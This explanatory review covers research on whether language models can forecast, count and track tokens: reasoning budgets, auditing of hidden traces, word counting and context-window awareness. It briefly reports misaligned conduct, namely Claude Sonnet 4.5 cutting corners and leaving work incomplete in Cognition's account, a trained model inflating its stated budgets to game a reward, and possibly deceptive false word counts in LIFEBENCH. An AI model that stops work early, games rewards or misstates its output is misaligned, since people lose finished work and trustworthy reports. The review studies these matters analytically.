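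The Qwen3-8B figures have several possible explanations. The model may have tried to reach both lengths and lost track, since it has no counter to read. It may instead have treated the numbers as rough signals to be brief or thorough. Or the problems may have needed about 400 tokens and left little to work out beyond 700. Showing the model a running token count, as Xiao and colleagues did for written text, would help distinguish these explanations. If the model then kept to its budget, it had probably been losing track of length. If its token use hardly changed, the cause would more likely be the difficulty of the problems or how much weight the model gives the request.

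The difference between R1 and Qwen3-8B may also come from the difficulty of the problems, because AIME is much harder than GSM8K and neither test ran both models on the same problems.

*From Medprompt to o1* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview used significantly more reasoning tokens, and performed better, when the prompt told it to reason for longer. This shows that wording can change the length of a trace, but not that the model can produce a trace of a specified length.

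Verma also ran Qwen3-8B with a hard cap of 256 tokens on the trace and answer together. Every response reached the cap before the model began its answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. The traces stayed within the limit only because the cap cut them off. In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a large thinking budget for finding quotations in transcripts, and it typically used only 600 to 850 tokens. Staying below such a generous limit doesn't show whether a model can forecast how many tokens it will use.

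### Asking the model to choose its own budget

*Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, December 2024) came before most of this work on reasoning models and proposed a method called TALE. TALE first asks a model to estimate the minimum number of tokens it needs to answer a question completely and accurately. A second prompt then includes that estimate and tells the model to reason step by step using fewer tokens. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which writes its reasoning in the visible response rather than in a separate trace.

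One example problem asks how long a boat takes to return at 30 miles per hour after sailing out for three hours at 50. GPT-4o-mini estimated that a response would need a minimum of 26 tokens. With that budget in the prompt it used 68, compared with 271 when simply told to reason step by step. The budget worked well, because the response was correct and about a quarter as long, although 26 would be 62% too low as a forecast. Han and colleagues never asked the model how many tokens it expected to use, so their results show how it chooses budgets rather than how accurately it forecasts.

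Across six sets of mathematics questions, the method cut GPT-4o-mini's average output from 461 tokens to 149, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.0%. It also cut the output of o3-mini, which is a reasoning model, unlike GPT-4o-mini, from 1,164 tokens to 678 on college-level problems, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 97%.

To judge the model's estimates, Han and colleagues first searched for a good token budget for each question. They started from the length of an ordinary step-by-step response and kept halving the budget as long as the answer stayed correct and token use kept falling. They defined the ideal range as the third of the workable budgets that together led to the lowest token use. The model's estimates fell inside this range 60.6% of the time, and the rest missed it by 110 tokens on average. The paper incorrectly describes 60.6% as more than two-thirds. The estimates were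 still better than random choice, since a budget picked at random from the workable ones would land in the range only about a third of the time.

Very small budgets sometimes led to longer outputs than larger budgets did. On a question about the length of someone's after-work activities, GPT-4o-mini used 258 tokens without a budget, 86 with a budget of 50 and 157 with a budget of 10. Han and colleagues call this rebound token elasticity. They explain that a model that cannot meet a tight limit stops following it and returns to longer reasoning. This is plausible for a limit of 10 tokens, which hardly leaves room for the calculation, but they did not test it separately.

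The averages show much less of a rebound, levelling off at about 220 tokens. The model used an average of 654 tokens when the budget equalled the length of an ordinary response, and 245, 222 and 223 tokens when the budget was a quarter, a sixteenth and a thirty-second of that length. Token use may have rebounded on some questions while it kept falling on others, so a smaller budget could either reduce or increase token use on a given question.

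A budget fixed in advance cannot account for mistakes the model makes later. *MetaCtrl* (2026) therefore replaces the single estimate with a trained controller that decides during reasoning whether to continue, change direction or stop.

### Training a model to set a budget and keep to it

Li and colleagues trained models to state a token budget for each solution, including the reasoning, before writing it. They worked mainly with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small model from the snail example. They first trained the model to imitate solved problems whose stated budget was the true length of the solution. The model then generated its own budgets and solutions and received a numerical reward for each attempt.

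The reward prioritised correct answers. It also penalised a budget larger than the length of the original model's correct solution, and it gave the lowest length score to any solution that differed from the budget by more than a tolerance *α*. Within the tolerance, the best length for a correct answer was (1 − *α*) times the budget. With *α* = 0.5 and a budget of 1,000 tokens, a correct solution received the highest reward at 500 tokens, so the reward did not encourage an accurate forecast. When Li and colleagues kept the tolerance loose, the model inflated its budgets late in training so that its solutions would fall near the lower edge of the accepted range. For their main models, they gradually reduced *α* from 6.0 to 0.1.

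In a version trained with *α* = 0.2, 96% of solutions came within 50% of the stated budget and 65% came within 20%. Comparing the two stages shows how much of this accuracy came from the reward. The researchers ran both stages with two sets of starting examples. One contained GSM8K problems the small model had solved itself, and the other, s1k, contained hard problems solved by the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

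| Starting examples and stage | GSM8K: average length | GSM8K: within 50% | MATH: average length | MATH: within 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, imitation only | 1,004 | 86% | 3,043 | 41% |
| GSM8K, after reward | 524 | 98% | 780 | 96% |
| s1k, imitation only | 1,983 | 22% | 4,001 | 23% |
| s1k, after reward | 662 | 71% | 919 | 78% |

The imitation-only figures are closer to a test of forecasting, because the model had not yet been rewarded for matching its number. It apparently learned to predict its length on school problems, but much less well on MATH's competition problems. The s1k examples probably taught it the wrong lengths, since R1's solutions averaged 7,677 tokens and the small model's were far shorter. After the reward stage, the solutions were shorter and closer to the budgets, so much of the improvement probably came from writing to fit the number. Li and colleagues do not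 say how often a constant guess would have come within 50%, so even the 86% may be partly due to solutions to school problems having similar lengths.

Li and colleagues also replaced the model's budget with their own numbers, from 50 to 2,000, much like the random-number test proposed earlier for ordinary answers. The average length rose linearly with the imposed budget, but they describe the slope as only moderate. When the model set its own budget, each extra token in the budget was associated with 1.03 extra tokens of solution on MATH problems and 0.79 on GSM8K. So the stated number does influence the length, but the close match also depends on the model choosing a number that suits the problem.

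Only part of the savings came from the budget. On GSM8K, training the main 1.5-billion-parameter model with rewards for format and correct answers alone cut its average from 2,865 tokens to 1,258, and the full reward cut it to 1,232. On AIME 2025, those two rewards cut the average from 14,444 tokens to 11,095, and the full reward cut it to 4,288. Shorter reasoning could cause errors. In the snail problem, the trained model confused the fish in one aquarium with the fish in both and answered 14.

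Marjanović and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a small training experiment, where rewarding the model for staying within a budget could reduce its accuracy.

### Estimating another model's hidden trace

Companies that hide reasoning traces still charge for them, and customers have to rely on the companies' token counts. Wang and colleagues proposed checking those counts with a separate model, a method they call predictive auditing. The model reads the problem, the finished solution and the token length of each, then estimates how many tokens the reasoning took. If a company's count is much higher than the estimate, the customer has a reason to investigate.

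The researchers trained auditors with 1 to 3 billion parameters on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it. Both models' traces are visible, so the researchers knew the true lengths. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 33% of the true length. The table compares the best auditor for each kind of problem with a small neural network that used only the lengths of the problem and solution.

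| Problems | Best auditor | Lengths only |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 88.4% | 67.9% |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 27.1% |
| Coding | 65.3% | 45.0% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 45.0% |

The high score for general reasoning is largely due to the narrow range of lengths. When Wang and colleagues divided those traces into five groups of roughly equal size, the middle three covered only 500 to 1,100 tokens. A constant guess of 800 would count as correct for every trace between about 600 and 1,190 tokens, covering all of two groups and part of two others. The mathematics traces ranged from under 2,000 tokens to over 10,000, so a constant guess would do much worse, which makes the auditor's 63.8% more impressive.

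The auditors are more useful for a large bill than for a single request, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. On mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter auditor had an average error of 30.6% per trace but an error of 6.7% on the total for all traces. A company could still add 5% to every count without being detected. The method also requires the company to release genuine sample traces for training, and the researchers did not test it on a commercial model's hidden traces.

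Estimating the length of another model's trace in this way differs from a model forecasting its own. The auditor is given the finished solution, which may show how complicated the work was, and it has been trained on many traces of known length. A model making a forecast has only the problem and, unless someone has trained it for the task, no feedback on its past lengths, though it does have its own activations, which the auditor lacks. An accurate auditor therefore shows that problems and solutions contain information about trace length, but not that the model that generated the trace could have predicted that length.

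### Direct tests of self-estimation

There appears to be little direct evidence on whether a reasoning model can state the length of its own trace without being trained to do so. *Lost in Context* (2026) asks models how many tokens a puzzle solution took, but its prompt tells them not to count the reasoning. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) has coding agents forecast their total input and output tokens, which they tend to underestimate, but does not ask for a separate reasoning count.

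The separate-run test suggested for ordinary answers would also work for hidden traces, because OpenAI's usage records give the number of reasoning tokens. The tester could ask for the forecast with reasoning effort set to "none", which OpenAI's reasoning models accept, so that the model doesn't solve the problem in a trace first. The runs used to measure the true lengths would all have the same higher effort setting.

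Asking a model how long it has just reasoned is a different test, and the result depends on whether the developer keeps the reasoning trace in the context. If the trace is still there, the model can try to count it. If not, the model has to infer the length from the problem and the solution, much as Wang and colleagues' auditor does, but without the auditor's training.

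## Counting the tokens in a finished text

Once a text is finished, its length is fixed. Models still miscount its tokens, because having every token in context does not give them the total.

Most language models combine information from earlier tokens through attention, which takes a weighted average over positions. This average doesn't preserve the number of tokens, just as the average height of a crowd doesn't reveal how many people are in it. The model also receives position signals, and it could work out the length from the positions of the first and last tokens. But it would have to learn to subtract one position from the other and express the result in digits, and ordinary training text gives it little practice because people rarely write down how many tokens a passage contains. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also cites theoretical work suggesting that attention-based models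 of a fixed size struggle with simple counting.

### Estimating and enumerating

A model asked for a count can estimate it by immediately giving a number that seems right for a text of that size and kind. It can also enumerate the items by writing them out with a running number, as in "1 The, 2 committee, 3 met, 4 on, 5 Tuesday". At each step it only has to copy the next item and add one to a number already in its context, and the last number is the count. A reasoning model can enumerate in its trace, and other models can do it in the visible answer if the prompt allows.

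Enumeration uses many tokens. If each item takes five tokens, including its number and punctuation, counting a 400-token summary takes 2,000 tokens. Counting a 30,000-token report would take 150,000, more than Claude Fable 5 can generate in one response. A model could use fewer tokens by estimating the length of each sentence and adding up the estimates, but their errors would carry over into the total.

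Tokens are also harder to list than words. Spaces separate English words, but nothing in the text shows where the tokenizer has split a long word, so the model must have learned the split. A model that counts words as tokens will usually undercount, because English text normally contains more tokens than words.

### Asking models to count their own summaries

Xiao and colleagues collected 1,000 summaries from three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and asked each model to count the tokens in its own summaries. The models had summarised US government reports from the GovReport collection, with a random target between 100 and 400 tokens for each summary. The counting question did not mention the target, so the model could not simply repeat it.

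For all three models, the mean absolute error rose strongly with the length of the summary. The researchers found the same pattern when they used targets of 100 to 400 words or 5 to 30 sentences and asked for counts in those units. They conclude that models can measure short texts accurately but lose this ability as the texts get longer.

The growing error has other possible explanations. A model whose estimates were always 20% too low would miss by 20 tokens on a 100-token summary and by 80 on a 400-token one, though the proportional error is the same. A model that answered "150" every time, regardless of the summary, would also have an error that grew with length above 150 tokens. Rank correlation would distinguish these two cases. A constant guess would also provide a baseline for judging the size of the errors. If the lengths were spread evenly between 100 and 400 tokens, guessing 250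 every time would miss by 75 on average.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the models estimated the number of tokens or counted them. The researchers told the models to put the number in a box, but neither asked for step-by-step counting nor ruled it out. Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before answering or answer directly, and the paper doesn't specify which setting the researchers used.

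Llama judged length much better in words than in tokens. Its training data may have included more examples of word counts, since essay assignments, submission rules and articles about writing often mention them. Llama was also better at writing to a target length when the target was in words. On GovReport, it missed targets of 100 to 400 words by an average of 32.8 words, but missed targets of 100 to 400 tokens by an average of 108.7 tokens. Writing exactly 250 tokens each time would have reduced the average miss to 86 tokens.

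Xiao and colleagues take this match, and a similar one between the two Qwen3 models, as evidence that keeping track of length is important for controlling it. Another possible explanation for Llama's results is that it has a poor sense of how much text 300 tokens is, which would make it bad at both counting and writing to length even if it never counted while writing.

### Supplying the count during writing

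If models miss a requested length because they lose count, giving them the count should help. Xiao and colleagues tested this with the external program mentioned earlier. After each sentence, the program adds a short tag with the number of tokens used, and the prompt explains what the tag means.

The table shows how far the GovReport summaries were from the requested number of tokens, and how many came within 10 tokens of it.

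| Model | Mean absolute error, no count | Mean absolute error, with count | Within 10 tokens, no count | Within 10 tokens, with count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.2 | 61.3 | 12% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 22.8 | 15% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 108.7 | 33.9 | 6% | 41% |

The running count cut the error by more than half for Qwen3-8B and by more than two-thirds for Llama. Qwen3-4B's average error rose slightly, even though nearly twice as many of its summaries came within 10 tokens of the target, because the rest missed by more. The figures in the table imply that summaries outside that margin missed by about 65 tokens on average without the count and by at least 75 with it.

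Qwen3-4B could use a running count in other conditions. When the targets and inserted counts were in words, the count reduced its average error from 70.7 words to 32.0. With a worked example in the prompt, the count reduced its error in tokens from 59.1 to 26.3. The small model therefore seems to have needed an example of how to use the token count.

The count can also lower the quality of the text. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rated the summaries, and the average rating fell from 4.94 to 4.64 out of 5 for Qwen3-4B and from 4.96 to 4.84 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's ratings fell more on ELI5, a collection of general questions that need long answers, from 7.83 to 6.78 out of 10. Its average length error on ELI5 also rose slightly, from 59.8 tokens to 61.0, although the share of answers within 10 tokens of the target rose from 9% to 37%. Xiao and colleagues observe that the models sometimes reached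 the target length without regard to the quality of the answer.

The improvements on GovReport suggest that Qwen3-8B and Llama struggled in large part because they lacked a reliable count. However, the tags also remind the model of the length requirement after every sentence. Researchers could separate the effect of the count from that of the reminder by inserting tags that mention length without giving a number, or tags that give a false number. If a tag said 300 tokens when the model had used 200, and the model then stopped about 100 tokens early, this would show that it was relying on the number.

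Other results show that poor counting isn't the only cause. One worked example, with no running count, cut Qwen3-8B's error on ELI5 from 59.8 tokens to 30.6. On a task of writing short biographies, it cut the error from 78.9 to 27.7, almost as much as the running count did (to 22.8). An example can show the model how much text a given number of tokens is, though it can't keep count for the model. On GovReport, however, the example raised the error from 52.0 to 59.5.

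Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own answers to ELI5 questions, changing the length requested in each prompt to within 10 tokens of the answer's true length. This reduced the error to 23.7 tokens without a running count, and to 16.4 when both the training and the test included one. A model can therefore learn to write much closer to a requested length without an external counter.

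Even with an exact count, a model will probably miss its target length by some amount, because when it has 20 tokens left at the end of a sentence, it still has to judge whether another sentence will fit. If every sentence were 30 tokens long and the model always stopped at the sentence end nearest the target, it would miss by 7.5 tokens on average.

### Word counts anchored to the request

Xiao and colleagues removed the requested length before asking for a count, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) left it in the context in *LIFEBENCH*. They asked 26 models to write texts of 128 to 8,192 words in English, or the same number of characters in Chinese, and to state the word count at the end of each. They told the models to give the actual number of words, not the requested one.

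Most models wrote too much when the requested length was short and too little when it was long. Their stated counts consistently fell between the requested length and the actual length. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models anchor their estimates to the request, starting from the requested number and adjusting too little. Anchoring was strongest in GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, which stated counts that matched the request even when its texts were longer or shorter.

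The direction of the errors supports this explanation. The four representative models in Zhang and colleagues' study wrote too much when asked for short responses and underestimated the length, and wrote too little when asked for long ones and overestimated it. A pull towards the requested length would produce both errors, whereas a pull towards a typical length would produce the opposite ones.

Anchoring can look like accurate counting when a model writes close to the requested length. In this invented example, the model follows the request closely in the first case and falls far short in the second:

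| Requested words | Words written | Stated count | Error in the stated count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 520 | 500 | −4% |
| 4,000 | 1,600 | 3,600 | +125% |

A tester who used only requests like the first would conclude that the model counts well, although it could have produced the number before writing the text. The same problem affects the link that Zhang and colleagues report between accurate word counts and good length control. They found that o3-mini was among the most accurate models at stating its word counts. It was also the best of the 26 models at following length requests in the main test, missing the requested length by 5% to 8% on average for requests of 128 to 1,024 words. It could therefore have stated nearly correct counts in that range by repeating the requested length.

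The same strategy would have failed badly for GLM-4-9B-Chat. When asked for exactly 8,192 words, it missed the target by 87% on average, almost always by writing too little, so it typically wrote about 1,100 words. A stated count of 8,192 would be more than seven times the true number.

A fair test would check whether the model's stated count is closer to the true count than the requested length is. If it is, the model has used some information from the text. Testers could also give a model a finished 600-word text, falsely claim that someone requested 1,000 words, and measure how far its count moves towards 1,000.

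Zhang and colleagues suggest that some false counts might be a form of deceptive reporting. Their experiment can't distinguish deception from ignorance, because a model could state the same wrong word count whether or not it knew the right one. It would help to have the model count the words in the text alone, without seeing the request for a particular length. If it counted accurately then but repeated the requested number when the request was present, it would have ignored or misstated information that it could use.

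For requests of 512 words or more, the researchers also told the models to insert a marker after every 100 words. At short and moderate lengths, most models placed the markers about 100 words apart. The gaps varied more in longer texts, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they ranged from 50 to 800 words. Only a few models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on, stayed precise at every length.

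Markers placed about every 100 words could give a model an approximate running count, since nine markers would mean about 900 words. But they don't necessarily show that the model counted the words in between. A paragraph is often about 100 words long, so a model could get similar spacing by putting a marker after each paragraph. Asking for a marker every 70 or 130 words would help distinguish counting from a habit of writing paragraphs of a certain length.

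### Exact counts of up to 254 words

Zhao and colleagues' TASE tests how well models process small units of text. In its counting test, models count words in English and individual characters in Chinese and Korean, although the name TASE refers to tokens. The English texts are sequences of 5 to 254 consecutive words from a standard word list, with up to four texts of each length. A model therefore can't infer the length from the usual size of an email or a summary, and always guessing the same number would be right for about one text in 250.

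An answer counted as correct only if it was exact. Averaged over more than 20 models, accuracy was above 60% for texts under 10 words but below 20% for texts over 75 words. In a companion test, models had to write a sentence with an exact number of words, and accuracy fell similarly, from over 60% to under 10%.

These figures count only exact answers as correct, whereas Xiao and colleagues measured average error. A count of 199 for a 200-word text scores zero, the same as a count of 50. A model whose estimates are always within 2% would get nearly every 10-word text right but miss many of the 200-word texts. The fall in accuracy therefore shows that most models can't count long texts exactly, but it doesn't show how large their errors are.

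Models that count item by item would also become less accurate with length, because each extra item is another chance to make a mistake. If a model handles each word correctly with probability *q*, and mistakes are independent and never cancel out, it counts an *n*-word text correctly with probability *qⁿ*. With *q* = 0.99, that probability is 90% for 10 words, 47% for 75 and 8% for 250. To count 80% of 250-word texts correctly, the model could make only about one mistake per 1,100 words.

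OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, reached that level. Its accuracy stayed between 80% and 100% at all lengths, in both counting and writing to length. Zhao and colleagues combine the two tasks into one score, averaged over the three languages. On this score, o3 got 93.7% and human volunteers got 98.2%. The next best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52.2%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (46.2%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (37.6%). Claude Opus 4 scored 28.7%.

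The weaker models did much better when the correct count was small. In another TASE test, models had to count how often a given word or character appeared in a text, and the answer was always between 1 and 10. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.9%, both better than the human volunteers' 89.1%. These models can evidently pick out and count a few items, so their difficulty is keeping an exact count over a hundred or more.

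### Did o3 count the words one by one?

Zhao and colleagues attribute o3's success to its architecture or training. The model may also have numbered the words in its reasoning trace. Numbering 254 words at five tokens each would take about 1,300 tokens, and the researchers allowed up to 16,384 per response. They don't show any of o3's traces, so the experiment doesn't establish how it counted.

Some other TASE results suggest that working step by step helps. Telling models to think step by step raised o1-mini's average score on TASE's five word- and character-level tasks from 23.2% to 37.5%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 12.5% to 19.8%. The score of Doubao-lite, a small ByteDance model, barely changed, from 12.8% to 12.9%. These averages include tasks such as rearranging words, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from counting.

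The researchers also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on TASE's tasks. For counting, the reward was 1/(1 + *e*²), where *e* was the error in the count, so an exact answer earned 1, one off by one earned 0.5 and one off by three earned 0.1. The model's combined score for counting and writing to length rose from 4.9% to 27.2%. Its average response across all of TASE's tasks also grew from 403 characters to 2,072, although the reward depended only on the final answer. The longer responses could mean that the model had learned to work through items one at a time, as in one example from the rearranging task where it first lists the characters separately. However, the average length doesn't show whether it did this when counting.

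Zhang and colleagues observed Claude 3.7 Sonnet counting words in its reasoning traces. When asked for a text of a given length, the model wrote a draft in its trace, counted the words and revised the draft if the count was wrong. They found that this helped only partly with short texts and failed with longer ones. One reason may be the number of tokens that counting uses. At five tokens per word, counting one draft of 8,192 words would take about 41,000 tokens, and each revision would need a new count.

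On requests for exactly 16 words, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same with a reasoning trace as without one (58.0 and 58.5 out of 100). On requests for 8,192 words, it scored 36.1 with the trace and 25.9 without. The trace may therefore help with long texts in ways other than exact counting, such as by letting the model plan how much to write in each part.

A reasoning trace also doesn't guarantee an accurate count. DeepSeek-R1 generates long traces, but in Zhao and colleagues' test its accuracy still fell steadily as the texts grew longer. It may have estimated instead of counting one by one, or made mistakes during a long count.

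Researchers could investigate o3's method without seeing its traces by giving it texts of 50, 100 and 200 words and comparing the number of reasoning tokens in OpenAI's usage records. That number should rise by several tokens for every extra word if o3 enumerated, but hardly change if it estimated.

The same method would work for newer models and longer texts. All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier. The two tests that supplied the text to be counted used short texts, with targets of at most 400 tokens in one and a maximum of 254 words in the other. Testing with texts of several thousand tokens would show whether a model that counts short texts exactly keeps enumerating when that takes much more computation, or switches to an estimate.

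## Knowing how much of the context window has been used

The longest text a model has to measure is usually its own context. To decide whether to open another file, an agent needs the number of tokens left, which is the size of the window minus the number of tokens used.

In an invented example, a model has used 120,000 tokens of a 1,000,000-token window, which leaves 880,000. It estimates that it has used 90,000 and assumes the window is 200,000, so it reports 110,000 left. It has underestimated both the tokens used and the tokens left. If it had known the right window size, it would have reported 910,000 left, which is an overestimate. A tester who asks only how many tokens are left can't tell whether the model misjudged the tokens used, the window size, or both.

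### What a model can learn in training

The size of the window depends on the product as well as the model. In October 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a window of 200,000 tokens as standard, 500,000 for enterprise users of its chat app and 1,000,000 for some API customers. Claude Opus 4.8 has a window of 1,000,000 tokens on the API but 500,000 in the chat app, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. A model can learn common window sizes in training, but it has to get the size for the current session from the context.

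A model could learn to estimate how many tokens have been used, because the text itself is in the context. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on training models to follow length instructions, used probes to look for this information in a model's activations. At the last token of a response, the activations contained the response's length from the second layer onwards. *LARFT* concludes that the model keeps a running count, though the probes may only have picked up its position signals. Either way, the model would still have to learn to state the length.

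The number left requires no further knowledge, only a subtraction, but it inherits the errors in both of the other figures.

### Why unaided estimates go wrong

Users can't see some of the context. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulation of a session in its coding tool Claude Code, starts with a hidden system prompt of 4,200 tokens. The model processes this prompt and could include it in an estimate. If it counted only the messages, it would report 1,000 tokens for a short exchange that takes up 5,200. The same omission would hardly matter in a session of 100,000 tokens.

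Tool results matter more as a session grows. In the web-research tests in *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen et al., 2026), a search returned ten snippets of 512 tokens each, and opening a document could add up to 8,192 tokens. One search and one long document could add more than 13,000 tokens, although the model had written only two short commands. An estimate of context use based on how much the model has written would be far too low. Logs and code also split into tokens differently from ordinary prose, and images take up tokens without adding any words to count.

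Developers also remove text to make room. Compaction replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary, and context editing deletes old tool results. For some models, the API also strips old reasoning traces. Suppose a conversation contains 60,000 tokens, including 25,000 from old traces, and a new turn adds 5,000. The conversation then takes up 40,000 tokens of the window with Sonnet 4.5, for which the API strips old traces, and 65,000 with Sonnet 4.6, for which it keeps them by default.

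Removing text from the context window frees space, so a correct estimate of use should fall. But a 3,000-token summary that describes hours of work on 60 files could lead a model to estimate that the window is nearly full. Any usage figure from before the removal is also out of date. Shao and colleagues warn that frequent interventions by outside software can leave stale information in an edited context.

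### The figures Anthropic supplies

Anthropic gives some Claude models a running count of their token use through a feature called context awareness. The API includes the total size of the context window in the system prompt of every request. After each tool call, it adds an update, such as 35,000 tokens used out of 200,000, with 165,000 remaining, so the model doesn't have to count or subtract. Developers don't have to turn the feature on.

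The documentation describes usage updates only after tool calls. If a model writes 20,000 tokens between two calls, its latest figure is 20,000 tokens behind by the time it finishes writing. In a conversation without tools, the model would have the size of the window but no usage figure.

Anthropic also trained models to use these figures. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) explains that agents in training were reaching the limit of the context window more often. Anthropic therefore gave the model precise information about how much of the window it had used, so that it would learn to finish when the limit was near and keep working when it was far away. Anthropic found that this, along with other measures, reduced the model's tendency to stop early or cut corners.

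Most of the newest Claude models do not get the automatic figures. Developers can give them a task budget instead, as the lists in Anthropic's documentation show:

| Model | Automatic window figures | Optional task budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Not listed |
| Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.6 | Not listed | No |
| Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5 and 5.1 | No | Yes |

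A task budget limits how many tokens the model uses on a task, and its countdown does not measure the room left in the context window. In one of Anthropic's examples, a developer sets a budget of 128,000 tokens, and the agent uses 45,000 before the developer's software summarises the conversation. The developer then passes on the remaining budget of 83,000. The context might now contain only a short summary, leaving nearly the whole window free, so a model that treated 83,000 as the room left in its window would be badly wrong.

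### Cognition's account of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how the company adapted its coding agent, Devin, to the new model. Cognition says Sonnet 4.5 was the first model it had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the model approached the limit, it began to summarise its progress and moved more quickly to finish its tasks. It sometimes took shortcuts or left work incomplete while plenty of room remained, apparently because it treated the window as nearly full. Cognition calls this "context anxiety".

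The model also wrote more notes for itself near the end of the window and ran more tool calls in parallel near the beginning. Instructions at the start of the prompt did not stop it from finishing early, so the engineers repeated them at the end.

Cognition adds that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and was "very precise about these wrong estimates". This could mean that the model gave exact-looking numbers, such as 41,350, or that it gave nearly the same wrong number each time. A developer could correct the estimates only in the second case.

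The company worked around this by enabling the version of Sonnet 4.5 with a 1-million-token window but capping use at 200,000 tokens, and the model stopped hurrying. For example, a model that starts to wrap up when its window is 80% full would do so at 160,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window. In a 1-million-token window it would do so at 800,000 tokens, which is above the cap.

Anthropic's documentation from the time supports this explanation, because the figure in the system prompt rose to 1,000,000 for customers with the larger window. If the model had relied only on a window size learned in training, enabling the larger window would probably have made no difference. The explanation is still conjecture, since Cognition doesn't mention the inserted figures. A drawback of the workaround is that the model gets no warning of the real limit, so the developer's software has to make room or stop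 the session before it reaches that limit.

Cognition published no measurements to support these observations, such as how many estimates it collected, how full the window was or how large the errors were. Anthropic independently observed the early stopping in Sonnet 4.5 when building software for long coding tasks, but the claim about low estimates rests on Cognition's account alone.

### How the low estimates could arise

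According to Anthropic's documentation, Sonnet 4.5 receives the exact number of tokens remaining after every tool call, so it should have been able to copy that number. No source explains why its estimates were too low, and the explanations below are conjecture.

Delay between updates can't be the whole explanation. The window fills up as the model writes, so an old figure would make the model overestimate the room left. An old figure would be too low only if something had removed text since the last update. Suppose the latest figures show 90,000 tokens used, including 30,000 of reasoning, and 110,000 left. When the user sends a new message, the API strips the old reasoning, which leaves room for 140,000 tokens before counting the new message. If the model repeats the old figure of 110,000, its estimate is precise but 30,000 tokens too low. Cognition's summarising software could have had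 a similar effect if a summary or note contained an old figure.

The model may also have subtracted room for its final answer or for work it expected to do. Its number would then be an estimate of the room for additional work, which is smaller than the room left in the window. Training on exact figures could also have taught the model to produce numbers of the same form even when it had no recent figure to copy. That would explain why the estimates looked precise, but not why they were always too low.

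To find the cause of a wrong estimate, a developer could log three numbers at the same moment: the tokens actually left, the last figure the model was given, and the model's own estimate. If the estimate matches the last figure, that would suggest the model is relying on outdated information. If it is below the actual number by a steady amount, that would suggest some tokens are being held in reserve.

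A model could stop early even if it correctly estimates how many tokens it has left. It might know that it has 60,000 left but overestimate how many the task needs. Training to finish near the limit may also have made it finish too soon.

In Anthropic's tests, compaction alone was not enough to keep Sonnet 4.5 working on long tasks, even though it frees up room in the context window. Anthropic had to clear the context completely and start a fresh agent with a structured handover note. This suggests that the model wasn't responding only to the room left, since it should then have stopped hurrying after compaction. One possible reason is that a summary of a long session still looks like the end of a long session, but Anthropic did not test this.

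### A controlled test without a counter

Shao and colleagues were developing agents that edit their own context. Such agents must detect when their context is getting full. The researchers gave three models the same 50 inputs of varying length and asked each to estimate the number of tokens in its context. They compared the estimates with the prompt lengths that the models' providers reported.

The models estimated the length of inputs that contained either no hint or a token count inserted a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. GPT-5.4's estimates were closest to the true lengths, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. The hints improved the estimates, and helped more when they were closer to the end of the input.

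On longer inputs, the models often gave the same few numbers, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400, which suggests that they were not counting each input. Shao and colleagues suggest that the numbers may come from token counts that the models encountered in training. A model that estimates 9,800 for inputs of different lengths has little idea of the exact count, even though the number looks precise. Something similar could explain why the wrong estimates that Cognition noticed were so precise.

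Later hints help partly because they leave less text to estimate. With a 10,000-token input and a hint at 7,500, the model only has to estimate the last 2,500 tokens. If it misjudges length by 20%, its error falls from 2,000 tokens without a hint to 500 with one. A model that just repeated the hint would also do better with later hints, since its answer would be 75% too low with a hint at a quarter of the input and 25% too low with one at three quarters. Better estimates with later hints therefore don't show that the models added their own count to the number supplied.

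Sonnet 4.6's error is the opposite of the one Cognition reported. Given the correct window size, a model that underestimates the tokens used will overestimate the tokens left. The two reports are compatible because they concern different models and conditions. Shao and colleagues gave the model a single prompt to measure, while Cognition observed long agent sessions with many tool calls.

The test also gives little evidence about nearly full windows. The recurring estimates were around 10,000 tokens or less. If the true lengths were similar, the inputs filled only about 1% of Sonnet 4.6's window of 1 million tokens. The researchers asked how many tokens had been used but did not ask separately for the window's size or the number of tokens left.

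In another experiment, Shao and colleagues let two open models decide when to edit a context limited to 32,000 tokens. On coding tasks in a terminal, the larger model's context typically peaked at 17,600 tokens (Qwen3.6-27B). The smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically reached 30,200 and made no edits in half of the tasks. It may have misjudged how full its context was, but it may also have been worse at deciding what to remove. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to shorten its context at a specified size, they reported the current size in every tool result rather than relying on the model's own estimate.

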